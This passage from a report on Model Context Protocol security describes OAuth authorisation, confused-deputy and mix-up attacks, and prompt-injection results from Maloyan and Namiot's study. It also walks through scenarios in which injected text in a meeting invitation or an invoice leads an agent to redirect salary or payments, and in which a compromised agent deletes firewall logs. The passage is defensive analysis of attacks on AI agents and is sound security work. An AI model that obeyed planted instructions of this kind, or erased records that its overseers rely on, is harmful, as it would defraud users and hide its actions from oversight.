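3. **Consent.** The client creates a one-time secret, records which authorisation server it has chosen and opens the employee's browser there. The request names the calendar server as the target. She signs in and approves.
4. **Token.** The authorisation server sends the browser back to the client with a short code. The client exchanges the code for an access token, using the secret to prove that it started the request. This technique, called PKCE, makes an intercepted code useless by itself.
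5. **Validation.** The client sends the token with every request, and the calendar server must check it every time.

In step 1, the description contains the authorisation server's name, called the issuer. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the client to discard the description if the issuer differs from the address the client used to find the description. Without this check, an attacker's site could impersonate the company's.

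For step 2, Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) recommends using an ID arranged in advance, if there is one. Most clients and servers have not arranged one, so the client presents a web address as its ID. The authorisation server fetches the document at that address, which gives the application's name and says where a code may be sent. The authorisation server can accept any such address or only those from domains it trusts. An older method, dynamic client registration, lets a client register automatically. The July revision deprecates this method but keeps it as a fallback.

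A web address shows who controls the document, but not which program is running on the employee's computer. A desktop application receives its authorisation code at an address on the local machine, so a malicious program there could present a well-known application's ID and collect the code. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges that the documents can't prevent this on their own. Authorisation servers must at least show the user where the code will go.

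The specification grades its rules with the words MUST, SHOULD and MAY. A developer with a good reason can depart from a SHOULD rule and still comply. The table sorts the main rules by these words.

| Rule in the July 2026 revision | Status |
|---|---|
| Use authorisation at all | Optional |
| Follow these rules if a remote server does use it | Recommended |
| Server publishes the location of its authorisation server | Required |
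| Client uses PKCE, and stops if the authorisation server lacks it | Required |
| Client names the target server when requesting a token | Required |
| Server rejects tokens issued for other services | Required |
| Client requests only the scopes it needs | Recommended |
| Authorisation server issues short-lived access tokens | Recommended |
| Authorisation server names itself in its reply | Recommended |

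"Required" here applies only to developers who adopt the authorisation rules in the first place.

The rules on scope do little to stop an agent's permissions from growing. If the agent tries something its token doesn't cover, such as deleting an appointment, the server should answer with the code 403 and list the scopes the call needs. The client can then ask the employee for a new token. It should request the old scopes along with the new ones so that it keeps the permissions it needs for other work. This spares her repeated prompts, but it also tends to widen the token's scope. After a few months, an agent that began by reading her calendar may also be able to change it and delete from it, and no step in the flow removes permissions the agent has stopped using.

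Local servers that exchange text with the application over STDIO should not follow this flow. They take their credentials from the environment, usually as a key or token that the user has put into the server's settings. There is no discovery, consent page or named target. If an owner gives a local GitHub server a classic token, the server can access every repository, which is the same access that made the Pacman leak possible.

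### A calendar token at the payroll server

The rule that a server must reject other services' tokens is easiest to understand from an example. Suppose the company also has a payroll server, and one authorisation server issues tokens for both. The employee has approved her agent's access to the calendar, and its token contains these fields:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Issuer | `https://login.example.com` |
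| User | The employee |
| Audience | `https://calendar.example.com` |
| Scope | `read` |
| Expiry | 15:00 today |

At 14:30 someone who has broken into the calendar server copies the token and sends it to the payroll server with a request for the employee's payslips.

If the payroll server does not check the token's audience, meaning the service it was issued for, a thief can use a token that an employee granted for viewing her appointments to get her payslips and learn her salary. The server accepts the token because it has a valid signature from a trusted issuer, has not expired, names a real employee and permits reading.

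With an audience check, the payroll server compares the audience field with its own address. The two differ, so the server must refuse the request with a 401. The thief can't change the field without invalidating the signature. A more specific scope, such as `calendar:read`, could also have prevented the theft, but only if the payroll server checked scopes and the two services used different scope names.

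The check does not protect the calendar. Until 15:00, the thief can read the employee's appointments, because the token is genuine and was issued for the calendar server.

Audience checking also depends on the authorisation server. A client must name its target, but Model Context Protocol notes that this binds the token to the target only when the authorisation server supports the feature. If the authorisation server ignores the name, the token may carry no audience that the calendar server can recognise. A calendar server that follows the rules must then reject the token, and the employee can't connect. Upgrading the authorisation server is the proper fix, but a developer who just wants the connection to work may switch off the check instead.

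### Forwarded tokens and skipped consent

Many MCP servers are a thin layer in front of an existing service. The payroll server, for example, might pass its requests to the programming interface (API) of an outside payroll company. The server would be easiest to build if the agent supplied a token for that API and the server forwarded it. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* calls this token passthrough, and the specification forbids it.

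Passthrough bypasses the audience check because the MCP server accepts a token issued for another service. Anyone with a stolen API token could then use the server as a relay. The server may also be unable to tell its clients apart, and the payroll company's log may show the wrong source for the server's requests, which makes an attack harder to investigate.

The specification therefore requires two tokens. The MCP server checks the token issued for it, then uses a separate token from the payroll company's authorisation server. This creates some work for the operator, because the server has to obtain the second token and keep it safe.

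Obtaining the second token creates an opportunity for another attack, in which the server becomes a confused deputy. A server that connects many clients to an outside company's API is called a proxy. The outside company may know the proxy by one fixed ID, whichever client is behind it. If the proxy also lets clients register themselves, and doesn't ask the user about each new one, an attacker can proceed as follows:

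1. The employee connects an honest client through the proxy. The payroll company asks for her consent, and she gives it. The company stores a cookie in her browser to remember that she has approved the proxy.
2. The attacker registers a client of their own with the proxy, giving their own website as the return address, and sends the employee a link.
3. She clicks on it. The payroll company finds the cookie, skips the consent page and sends a code to the proxy.
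4. The proxy exchanges this code for a payroll token, then creates a code of its own and sends it to the attacker's website.
5. The attacker exchanges the proxy's code for a token and can use the payroll API as the employee.

The employee approved the proxy while using a legitimate client, and the proxy applied her approval to the attacker's client. The Tymshare compiler made the same kind of error when it used its own licence for a file a user had named.

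Unlike prompt injection, this fault can be fully fixed with ordinary code. Before contacting the payroll company, the proxy must show its own consent page, which names the client, the permissions it wants and the address the code will be sent to. It must also keep a list of the clients each user has approved. The employee would then see a request from an application she had never heard of. She could still approve it by mistake, but the attacker could no longer gain access without her being asked. Model Context Protocol warns that some proxies remain exposed even though the July revision deprecates dynamic registration.

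### The mix-up attack

An agent connected to many servers may deal with several authorisation servers, and an attacker may control one of them. In a mix-up attack, the attacker gets the client to hand over a code that an honest authorisation server issued. Suppose the employee connects her agent to a quiz server that an attacker runs:

1. The client records the attacker's authorisation server as its choice and opens the login page there.
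2. That page immediately redirects her browser to her company's login page, with a request for payroll access in the client's name.
3. She sees a familiar page and approves. The company's authorisation server sends a code to the client.
4. The client treats the code as the attacker's reply. It sends the code to the attacker's server to exchange it for a token, along with the one-time secret.
5. The attacker uses both at the company's authorisation server and receives a payroll token.

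PKCE does not prevent this, because the client gives the attacker the secret. An audience check doesn't either, because the token that the payroll server receives was issued for that server. According to Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening*, the specification's authors consider such attacks "more prevalent in MCP's single-client, many-server deployment pattern". A traditional web application may use only one or two login services, whereas users connect an agent to whatever servers they find useful.

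The July revision adds a check between steps 3 and 4. An authorisation server should include its issuer name in the reply. Before sending the code anywhere, the client must compare this name with the one it recorded. Here the reply would contain the company's name but the record would contain the attacker's, so the client would stop.

This protection has a gap because the authorisation server doesn't have to send its name. The client must check the name if it is present. If it is missing, the client rejects the reply only if the authorisation server it recorded has announced that it always sends one. In a mix-up attack, the recorded server is the attacker's, which won't announce this. The employee is therefore safe only if her company's authorisation server sends its name. The maintainers expect to make this mandatory in a future revision.

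### The NSA's criticisms after the July revision

The US National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed the protocol in May 2026, two months before the latest revision. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) concludes that security depends on the discipline of each implementer rather than on guarantees in the protocol. The July revision addresses only some of the NSA's criticisms.

First, authorisation is optional. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), which the NSA cites, states this, and the July revision repeats it. The NSA writes that many implementations omit authentication, but gives no figure. Even a reliable count would be hard to interpret, because some servers, such as a public one that reports the weather, do not need authentication. The NSA is concerned that someone may later give such a server access to sensitive data, such as information about people at the location,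 without adding a login. It advises companies to scan their own networks for MCP servers that respond without a login. The result would be more useful to a particular company than a worldwide percentage.

The NSA also objects that a client and a server cannot exchange role permissions when they connect. A role is a set of permissions that belongs to a job, such as payroll clerk. The July revision adds no such exchange, and it removes the opening handshake that could have included one. The list of scopes that a server sends when it refuses a call is a partial substitute, and was already available when the NSA wrote. A payroll server can also enforce roles by itself once it knows who the user is. The protocol lacks a standard way for the host to learn in advance what an agent will be able to do with each server.

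The July text of the specification sets some requirements for handling tokens after they are issued, although the NSA writes that the core specification sets none. Servers must refuse expired tokens. Many clients also hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for obtaining new access tokens. If the client is an application that cannot keep a secret of its own, the authorisation server must replace the refresh token regularly. The July changelog does not list this rule as new, so it probably predates the NSA's document. The NSA's criticism is still largely right, because the specification sets no maximum lifetime for access tokens. It also leaves the workings of the authorisation server to its operator, so how soon a cancelled permission takes effect depends on that operator.

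The NSA's complaint about audit records also still holds. The agency found that many implementations keep no logs or only minimal ones, because the protocol leaves the requirements to each developer. The July revision deprecates the protocol's own logging feature and refers developers to OpenTelemetry, a general system for recording what software does. It also standardises the names of the fields that carry tracking information. An operator can use these fields to follow one tool call from the host through the MCP server to whatever that server contacts, as PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* explains. This makes good records easier to keep, but no rule requires a server to record who made a call or what it contained.

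The clearest improvement is the removal of sessions. The NSA had warned that an attacker who hijacked a session could impersonate a legitimate client. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a half-finished order, now gives the client a reference to it. An attacker could steal or guess this reference too, so the Model Context Protocol forbids servers to treat it as proof of identity and recommends tying each reference to the user who received it.

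The NSA recommends using a local server for private data, to reduce the risk of a leak. A local server keeps the data away from a remote publisher. But if it uses STDIO, it falls outside the authorisation rules, so the company has to limit the server's credentials itself.

### An experiment with and without the protocol

The NSA's document cites an academic paper, *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), that tries to measure whether the protocol itself makes attacks easier. Its test system runs the same attacks on the same tools, once through MCP servers and once through direct calls from the agent's software. The paper used 847 attack scenarios, with 398 from AgentDojo, 312 from InjecAgent (another benchmark of injection attacks) and 137 new ones aimed at MCP. It tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

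| Attack | Success with direct calls | Success through MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a file or record the agent reads | 31.2% | 47.8% |
| Instructions in a tool's response | 28.4% | 52.1% |
| One server's text misuses another server | 19.7% | 61.3% |
| A server sends its own prompt to the model | Not applicable | 67.2% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% |

The last type of attack used a feature called sampling, which let a server send a prompt for the client's model to answer. None of the three applications that Maloyan and Namiot examined showed the user that such a prompt came from a server.

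Maloyan and Namiot conclude that MCP's design raises attack success by 23–41%, but the increases in their table range from 17 to 42 percentage points, and the overall rate doubles. The cause of the increase is also uncertain. A model receives only text, whether or not it comes through MCP. If the tools, attacks and prompts were the same, the MCP system and the one it was compared with must have presented that text differently, and another developer's MCP application might present it in yet another way. When Maloyan and Namiot compared their MCP results with the original benchmarks' published results, they found a smaller rise of 7 to 15 points.

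The study is also dated. All three models are old, and it analyses a "v1.0" of December 2024, although none of the protocol's five releases has that date. The July revision deprecates sampling, but the feature will keep working for at least a year. The attack from one server on another is more likely to still work, because the authorisation changes do not affect it. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the user's own client sent the trusted server an ordinary call, and would have sent a valid token with it if required.

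Maloyan and Namiot propose an extension, AttestMCP, that would require signed proof of what a server may do, authenticate each message and ask the user before data passes between servers. In their tests it reduced overall attack success from 52.8% to 12.4%, with a typical delay of about 8 milliseconds per message. Separating the servers also made the agent less useful:

| Data passing between servers | Attack success | Tasks completed |
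|---|---|---|
| Always allowed | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Allowed if the user agrees | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Never allowed | 8.7% | 61.8% |

The middle option looks like the best compromise, but it relies on users to refuse suspicious requests. In Anthropic's study of approval prompts, most of the paid testers accepted a clearly dangerous command, so the 31.7% figure could overstate the protection in everyday use.

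### A valid token and the user's wishes

Suppose the company has done everything the July revision requires and recommends. The employee's agent has one token for the calendar server and another for the payroll server, which lets employees update their own details. An outsider sends her a meeting invitation and writes in the description that, before the meeting, the assistant should change the bank account for her salary to the number below. When she asks the agent to prepare her for tomorrow's meetings, it reads the note and calls the payroll server to change the account.

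The token is valid for the payroll server and its scope includes changes to personal details, so the server changes the account. As with the injected email in the ticket example, every check passes, because the token is the same whether the employee or the outsider prompted the call.

When the employee connected the agent, perhaps months earlier, she consented to a kind of action, not to this particular change. Central approval by her employer would have had the same limit. If the token had allowed only reading, the payroll server would have refused the call. The client could then have asked her for permission to make changes, and she might have wondered why the agent needed it to prepare for a meeting. But this works only until she allows changes for some good reason, after which the token permits any account number. To catch the fraud, a program or a person would have to check the call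 itself, comparing the new account number and its source with what she had asked for.

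## Enterprise-managed authorisation and the identity control plane

In the standard MCP flow, each employee decides which servers her agent connects to. A company with 500 employees and 12 servers could require 6,000 separate approvals. The security team has no central record of them, and when an employee leaves, the team has to cancel her access at each service. Employees can also connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

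Companies already solve this problem for ordinary software with an identity provider, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID, which signs employees in and confirms their identity to email, chat and other services. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) that was declared stable in June 2026, gives the identity provider the same role for MCP servers. An administrator approves a server once for a group of employees, and their agents connect to it when the employees sign in.

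The extension is one part of an identity control plane, the central systems that register agents, issue their credentials, set their access policy and record how they use that access. According to Biometric Update's *Identity control plane emerges as next battleground for AI agents*, the security companies building these systems want to establish who an agent acts for, what authority it has been given and how a company can govern its actions.

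### From sign-in to access token

Suppose an accounts clerk uses an agent to process suppliers' invoices, and an outside software company runs the payments server. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes a sequence that would work like this:

1. **Sign-in.** The clerk signs in to the AI application with her company account. The identity provider gives the client an identity token, a signed statement of who she is.
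2. **Request.** When the agent needs the payments server, the client sends the identity token back to the identity provider and asks for a grant. The request names the authorisation server that issues tokens for the payments server.
3. **Policy.** The identity provider checks the request against the company's rules, which may depend on the clerk's role, her groups and other conditions. It can issue the grant, issue it with fewer scopes than the client wanted, refuse, or demand a stronger form of sign-in.
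4. **Exchange.** The client presents the grant to the authorisation server, which checks it and issues an access token.
5. **Calls.** The client sends the access token with every tool call, as in the ordinary flow.

The clerk only has to sign in. If company policy doesn't let her use the payments server, the client never receives a token for it.

The grant's full name is the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG). An identity assertion is a signed statement about who a user is. A JWT (JSON Web Token) is a common format for such statements, and a client can exchange an authorisation grant for an access token. Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion*, a page for Python developers, describes the grant as "a statement that this user, through this client, may reach this MCP server".

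Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, define its fields. The clerk's grant might contain these:

| Field | Value | What the authorisation server does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The company's identity provider | Checks that it trusts this provider |
| User | The clerk | Finds her account at the payment company |
| Audience | The payment company's authorisation server | Rejects a grant meant for anyone else |
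| Client | The AI application | Checks that this application is presenting the grant |
| Resource | The payments server | Decides whether to allow access to it |
| Scope | Read invoices, draft payments | Accepts or narrows the list |
| Expiry | Five minutes after issue | Rejects the grant after that |

Because the grant names its audience, a thief who copied it could use it only at the payment company, and only by authenticating there as the AI application. This protection depends on the application keeping its own credentials secret. Parecki and colleagues therefore advise applications that cannot do so to use the ordinary flow, in which the user consents in her browser.

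The payment company's authorisation server, not the identity provider, issues the access token. It applies its own rules and can refuse the grant or give less access than the grant permits. For example, the employer's policy might let all accounts clerks draft payments, but the payment company might have locked this clerk's account after a suspected fraud.

The May 2026 version of the grant's specification was still a working draft, so its details may change even though the MCP extension that depends on it is stable.

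### Claude, Okta and the first servers

Anthropic was one of the first companies to adopt the extension. Administrators can use it to approve servers for employees across Claude, Claude Code and Cowork, another Anthropic agent product. According to Anthropic's instructions for companies that run MCP servers, Claude sends the signed grant to the server's authorisation server, which first checks that the issuer is the one registered for that customer's workspace. It then verifies the signature and the other fields, and returns an access token.

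The issuer check is important for a software company with many customers. If the payment company trusted every customer's identity provider equally, someone who controlled one customer's provider could issue a grant in the name of another customer's clerk.

Okta was the only supported identity provider at launch. Okta (2026) offered the connection to Claude in beta for seven services, including Asana, Atlassian and Figma. WorkOS, which sells login software to developers, reports that the general release on Claude added Datadog, Notion and Slack. However, Atlassian described its support as a private beta, so a company could not assume that every part of the connection was ready for general use.

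A company that uses another identity provider, or several AI applications, needs these products to work together. A group hosted by the OpenID Foundation has proposed a public test to show that companies can secure MCP traffic with shared standards and still choose their own clients, gateways and servers (OpenID Foundation, 2026). The companies' accounts explain how the exchange should work, but they are not evidence of how well it resists attack.

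The main change for employees is that they no longer see a consent page for each server. This prevents the attack from the previous section in which a payroll company remembered an employee's consent and applied it to an attacker's client, because the new flow never opens the consent page. A server that also keeps the ordinary flow may still be exposed. Employees lose the chance to notice an odd request, but this is probably a small loss because people accept approval prompts so readily.

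The identity provider's list of approved servers does not by itself stop an employee from using others. Extensions are optional, and Model Context Protocol notes that none is active by default. If the clerk connects her agent to a random-fact server like the one in the WhatsApp demonstration, that server need not request a grant, and the identity provider may have no record of the connection. A poisoned tool description could then misdirect the agent's calls to the approved payments server. To prevent this, administrators also have to restrict which servers the AI application can connect to.

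### How quickly access ends

When a company revokes an employee's access at the identity provider, clients can no longer get new grants for that employee, but a client may already hold an access token, which the payments server can accept without contacting the identity provider. Model Context Protocol's claim that revocation takes effect "immediately" across all clients is therefore true only of new grants. In Parecki and colleagues' examples, a grant lasts five minutes and an access token lasts 24 hours.

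Suppose the company dismisses the clerk and disables her account at 17:00 on Friday. Her client obtained a grant at 16:59 and exchanges it at 17:03. Unless the payment company has learned of the dismissal some other way, its authorisation server will issue a token that works until 17:03 on Saturday. An agent still running in the background could keep drafting payments until then.

These lifetimes are only examples, and an authorisation server can issue tokens that last an hour or less. Short lifetimes are less disruptive here than in the ordinary flow because the client can renew its access without interrupting anyone. Parecki and colleagues advise authorisation servers not to issue refresh tokens in this exchange, so once the grant has expired, the client has to get a new one from the identity provider, which applies the company's current policy. Before connecting a server, a company should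 find out how long its access tokens last and whether the vendor can cancel them early.

The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, describes how access can also change when an employee joins, moves between departments, gets a promotion or leaves. If the clerk moves to sales and the company removes her from the accounts group, her client can no longer obtain grants for the payments server. This is better than relying on approvals that nobody remembers to cancel, but it works only if somebody updates the group. An administrator who puts the wrong people in a group also gives all of them access at once.

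### Agents with their own identities

The extension identifies the employee and the AI application, but not necessarily the agent. If the clerk runs one agent for invoices and another for travel bookings in the same application, both may appear under the same client name. Parecki and colleagues allow a separate field for the party acting on the user's behalf, but leave the rules for it to later specifications. They also warn that a client's identity does not substitute for the actor's.

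*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends treating each agent as a distinct principal, meaning a party that a system can identify and give permissions to. Each agent would use its own cryptographic keys or certificates to prove its identity to services and other agents.

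The May 2026 guidance also recommends a trusted registry of agents. The invoice agent's entry could contain its key, its role, the tools it may use and its next review date. Services would refuse any agent or key that the registry does not list. The company would regularly compare the registry with the agents running, since an agent may stay active long after its project has ended.

Every agent also needs someone accountable for it. The agencies ask organisations to define legal accountability and ownership of risk in their policies. A simple way to do this is to name one employee as each agent's owner in the registry. When that employee leaves, the company can see which agents need a new owner or should be switched off.

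The agencies recommend replacing long-lived credentials with ones that expire when the job is complete, and requiring fresh proof of identity before every privileged call. A permanent key shared by several agents would have the same drawbacks as a shared password.

The guidance illustrates the danger of weak identity controls with an invented procurement agent. An organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's permissions to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

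A separate identity would not have prevented this, because the attacker was already acting through the genuine agent. Narrower permissions and regular reviews would have reduced the damage. The scenario supports combining these measures, but it does not show how well they work, and the guidance includes no measurements.

### Delegation records and logs

An agent may pass part of its work to another agent. For example, the clerk's invoice agent might start a sub-agent to read scanned documents. The log then has to distinguish between the clerk, her agent and the sub-agent. The agencies therefore want organisations to prohibit unapproved delegation, and to give delegations explicit expiry times and "recorded grant chains".

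For the scanned invoice, a useful record might show that the clerk authorised the invoice agent at 14:00, that the invoice agent gave the sub-agent permission to read invoice 8841 at 14:02, and that this permission ended at 14:12. The sub-agent would not need access to payments. If it tried to draft a payment, the payments server could refuse the call and record which agent made it.

The identity provider's central logs cover only part of an agent's activity. Model Context Protocol is meant to give administrators a single audit trail of access decisions across every connected server. But once the client has an access token, it sends its tool calls to the MCP server without going through the identity provider. The identity provider's log might show that the clerk's client obtained access to the payments server at 09:02, but not the 30 payments her agent drafted afterwards. The payments server,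 or a gateway in front of it, has to record those.

An attacker who controls an agent may also try to erase the evidence. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend keeping agents away from systems where they could write to logs, and holding any request to delete records until a person reviews it.

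According to the guidance, agents produce long, repetitive logs from which people struggle to extract anything useful. A complete log can help explain a theft afterwards, but it will not prevent one unless a person or program reacts to it in time.

### Three calls by an invoice agent

The identity provider decides whether the clerk's client may connect to the payments server, but a separate check must decide whether the agent may take a particular action there. A policy decision point compares each call with the company's rules, and a policy enforcement point allows or blocks it. The agencies recommend a central decision point that verifies identity and authorisation for each request.

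They want this check at every call because circumstances change after an agent starts, and an earlier decision to allow an action may no longer be correct. In one scenario, a support agent relies on stored authorisation decisions, so an attacker who has compromised its scheduling component can use account-management functions that should have required a new check.

Suppose the clerk's company sets these rules for its invoice agent:

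- It may read invoices.
- It may draft payments below £5,000, which a member of staff later releases.
- It may not change suppliers' bank details.

An attacker sends an invoice for £4,800 in the name of a regular supplier. A note on it explains that the supplier has changed banks and gives a new account number, which belongs to the attacker. The agent then makes three calls:

| Call | Relevant rule | Decision | Result |
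|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | The agent may read invoices | Allowed | The attacker's note enters the model's context |
| Replace the supplier's bank details | The agent may not change them | Refused | The supplier's record stays correct |
| Draft a payment of £4,800 to the new account | The amount is below £5,000 | Allowed | The draft names the attacker's account |

The policy system applied its rules correctly when it allowed the payment. The agent was on the register, its credential was valid and the amount was within the agent's limit. Nobody had written a rule about who could receive the money. The member of staff who releases the payment might notice the new account number, but she might also approve the payment because the supplier is familiar and the amount is normal.

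The company could close this opening by changing the tool. If `draft_payment` accepts only a supplier's reference number, the payments server can look up the account in its own records, and the agent cannot specify another one. The attacker could still send a false invoice that led the company to overpay a real supplier, but the money would not go to the attacker's account. If the company has to let agents enter account numbers, it needs to check where each number came from.

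The amount limit has a gap too. Ten invoices for £4,800 each would all pass, although together they come to £48,000. To catch this, the policy system would have to keep a running total for each agent, payee or day.

The refused attempt to change the bank details is a useful warning, because an invoice agent that tries something outside its role and then drafts a payment to an unknown account may well be under attack. The agencies recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The company could suspend the agent's ability to draft payments after the refused call. This would sometimes stop legitimate work, because suppliers do change banks and an agent may try to update the record when they do.

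### Approving a connection and approving an action

According to Model Context Protocol, the extension was originally proposed as a way for administrators to see and control which MCP servers people could use within an organisation. An administrator can decide on these connections in advance for thousands of employees, because the decision depends on their jobs and on whether the company trusts a server.

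The administrator cannot approve the £4,800 payment in advance because nobody has seen the invoice yet. She can only set rules that later calls must meet. An ordinary scope such as `payments.draft` permits the action but usually doesn't limit the amount. Parecki and colleagues also support structured authorisation details, which could carry a £5,000 limit from the identity provider to the payment company. The payments server would still have to interpret the limit and check every payment against it.

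Even then, as with the salary account in the previous section, a call that meets the limit may come from a stranger's note.

The table shows how far each part of the control plane helps.

| Problem | Main control | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| An unknown agent asks for access | Services refuse agents missing from the registry | An unregistered agent uses an employee's own sign-in |
| An agent keeps access after its job has ended | Central revocation and short-lived credentials | Calls succeed until the existing token expires |
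| Nobody can tell who took an action | Separate identities, delegation records and logs | The log shows which agent acted, but not whose text misled it |
| An agent exceeds its role | A policy decision on every call | A harmful call that meets every rule goes through |

The first three are common administrative failures that a company can largely fix with registers, deadlines and records. They are worth fixing even if the company never faces a prompt injection. Protection against harmful calls depends much more on how well someone has anticipated the harm and written a rule for it. A central system also concentrates credentials, which makes it a valuable target.

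### A central gateway or a policy engine in each service

One way for companies to check every agent call is to use a gateway, a program in front of their MCP servers through which all the calls pass. Ping Identity's *Agent Gateway* describes such a product. The gateway intercepts each call, checks that it carries a valid access token, and then works with the company's identity systems to apply more detailed rules and limit the number of requests.

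A gateway lets a security team enforce the same rules for all services. Traefik Labs, which sells gateways, argues that rules inside each application tend to weaken over time. For example, a check can stop working when a developer tidies up the login code or a library update changes a default setting. Because the team that owns the application also owns the check, the fault may go unnoticed until an audit weeks later. Rules in a gateway are separate from the application's code, so updating the application does not change them.

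IBM adds that new agents can connect through the same gateway instead of each needing custom permissions. This makes large deployments easier but can conflict with least privilege. An invoice agent and a travel agent need different access even if they share a gateway, and someone still has to define the access for each.

Michael Schwartz, founder of the identity software company Gluu, objects to relying on a gateway alone. In a talk reported in Biometric Update's *AI agent delegation via MCP has gaps a Murderbot could walk through*, he argued that this implies trusting all traffic beyond the gateway. Zero trust, an approach to security that the six agencies also recommend, is meant to avoid that assumption by having services check requests even when they come from inside the company's own network.

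The agencies' support-ticket scenario supports his point. After compromising the scheduling component, the attacker moves from the support agent to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. If those agents communicate directly with each other or with the billing service, their calls will not pass through a gateway at the entrance. A check inside the billing service could still block an improper refund.

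Schwartz proposes a policy engine in every service, each of which logs its own decisions. A service may also have information that a gateway lacks. For example, he says that access to data governed by agreements between organisations may depend on conditions unrelated to the agent requesting it. A general rule that "support agents may read customer records" would not account for a contract that forbids using one customer's records for a particular purpose.

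Schwartz's proposal creates more work, because a company with 40 services would have 40 engines to keep up to date and 40 streams of decisions to review. He acknowledges that people would need "more operational leverage" to use this much security data. Traefik Labs' objection also applies, because a team that controls the engine in its own service could switch it off or leave it with old rules.

He recommends writing the rules in Cedar, a policy language that software can analyse. Before deploying a new set of rules, a company could check whether any combination of them would let an invoice agent change bank details. This would help to find contradictions and accidental permissions, but not the missing rule about payees unless somebody thought to check for it.

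The two approaches can work together. A security team can write the common rules centrally and distribute them to the services, use a gateway to reject unknown agents and excessive traffic, and let each service make the decisions that depend on its own data. The agencies similarly advise against relying on any single security mechanism. A gateway may be enough for a small company with a few low-value tools, but a payment service needs its own checks because a single call that bypasses the gateway could be expensive.

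Neither arrangement stops the £4,800 payment without a rule about payees. The payment service is the best place for that rule because it holds the suppliers' correct account numbers, while a gateway would have to request them or keep a copy. But if an outside company runs the payment service, the customer can use only the rules that company offers. Its other options are to add the check at its own gateway or stop the agent from drafting payments.

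## The theft of a sales chatbot's stored access tokens

A company can check every call its own agents make and still lose data through an outside vendor that holds access tokens for its systems. In August 2025 attackers used tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chatbot that answers sales enquiries on companies' websites. Drift belonged to Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Customers had connected Drift to other services, most importantly Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support requests.

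The attackers used their own scripts to send database queries directly to Salesforce, with valid tokens that customers had granted to Drift. They used no prompt injection, and the chatbot's model took no part, so making the model more resistant to planted instructions would not have helped.

### From a GitHub account to customers' records

Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, where the vendor posts its security notices, outlines how the attackers obtained the tokens. Between March and June 2025 they had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where they downloaded code from several repositories, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then got into Drift's systems on the cloud platform Amazon Web Services (AWS) and obtained the OAuth tokens for customers' connections.

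Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, to investigate. Mandiant found that the attackers had used GitHub personal access tokens to look for secrets, and had taken code and "environment variable secrets", the passwords and keys that a program receives through its settings. One of these secrets may have given the attackers access to the AWS systems, but Salesloft has not said so, nor has it explained how they got into the GitHub account.

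| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–18 August | The attackers export data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 9 August | They use other Drift tokens to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 26 August | Google publishes its report |
| 28 August | Google warns that every token stored in or connected to Drift may be compromised |
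| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline, until 16 September |

Google's report *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the attackers queried Salesforce for records of support cases, customer accounts, users and possible sales. They exported the records and then searched them for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a service that stores company data. Larsen and colleagues conclude that the attackers' main purpose was to collect credentials.

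Salesloft at first told customers that the incident affected only those who had connected Drift to Salesforce. Google's discovery of the email tokens showed that this was wrong. Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift to other services with an API key, a fixed credential, had to revoke each key themselves.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The number that lost data is unknown. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* counts the identity company Okta among the 700 targets, although the attack on Okta failed. When CyberScoop wrote, nearly 40 companies had publicly said they were caught up in the attacks.

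### Three minutes in Cloudflare's support records

The internet security company Cloudflare (2025) used Drift to let website visitors contact it, and later published a timeline of the attackers' actions in its Salesforce account. They first logged in on the evening of 12 August and listed the kinds of record in the account. Over the next two days they studied how Cloudflare organised its support cases, counted its accounts, contacts and users, and looked up Salesforce's limit on requests. On 16 August they counted the support cases.

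The export began at 11:11:56 UTC on 17 August and took 3 minutes and 22 seconds. The attackers then deleted the export job to hide it, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs.

The attackers took customers' contact details and the text of support cases, but no attachments. Cloudflare does not ask customers to include secrets in these cases, but people sometimes paste in a key or a log when seeking technical help. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all. It saw no suspicious use of them.

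The sales chatbot's token gave access to what existing Cloudflare customers had told the support team, even though most of the chatbot's conversations were presumably with strangers asking about products and prices. A customer who had pasted a key into a support case might never have used the chatbot, and had no say in whether Cloudflare installed it. A company should rate such a tool by the most sensitive record its token can open, because rating it by its task will make it seem far less sensitive than it is. For Cloudflare, that meant treating the chatbot as carefully as the support system.

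The harm can also continue after a stolen token stops working. Cory Michal of the security company AppOmni told IT Brew (*Forgot about Salesforce data theft?*, 2026) that cancelling Drift's access closed the original route, but that attackers appeared to have taken other keys and tokens, which work until each customer replaces them. In January 2026 the food-delivery company Grubhub confirmed a data breach and extortion demands. IT Brew, citing BleepingComputer, reports that the attackers were using data from the Drift thefts.

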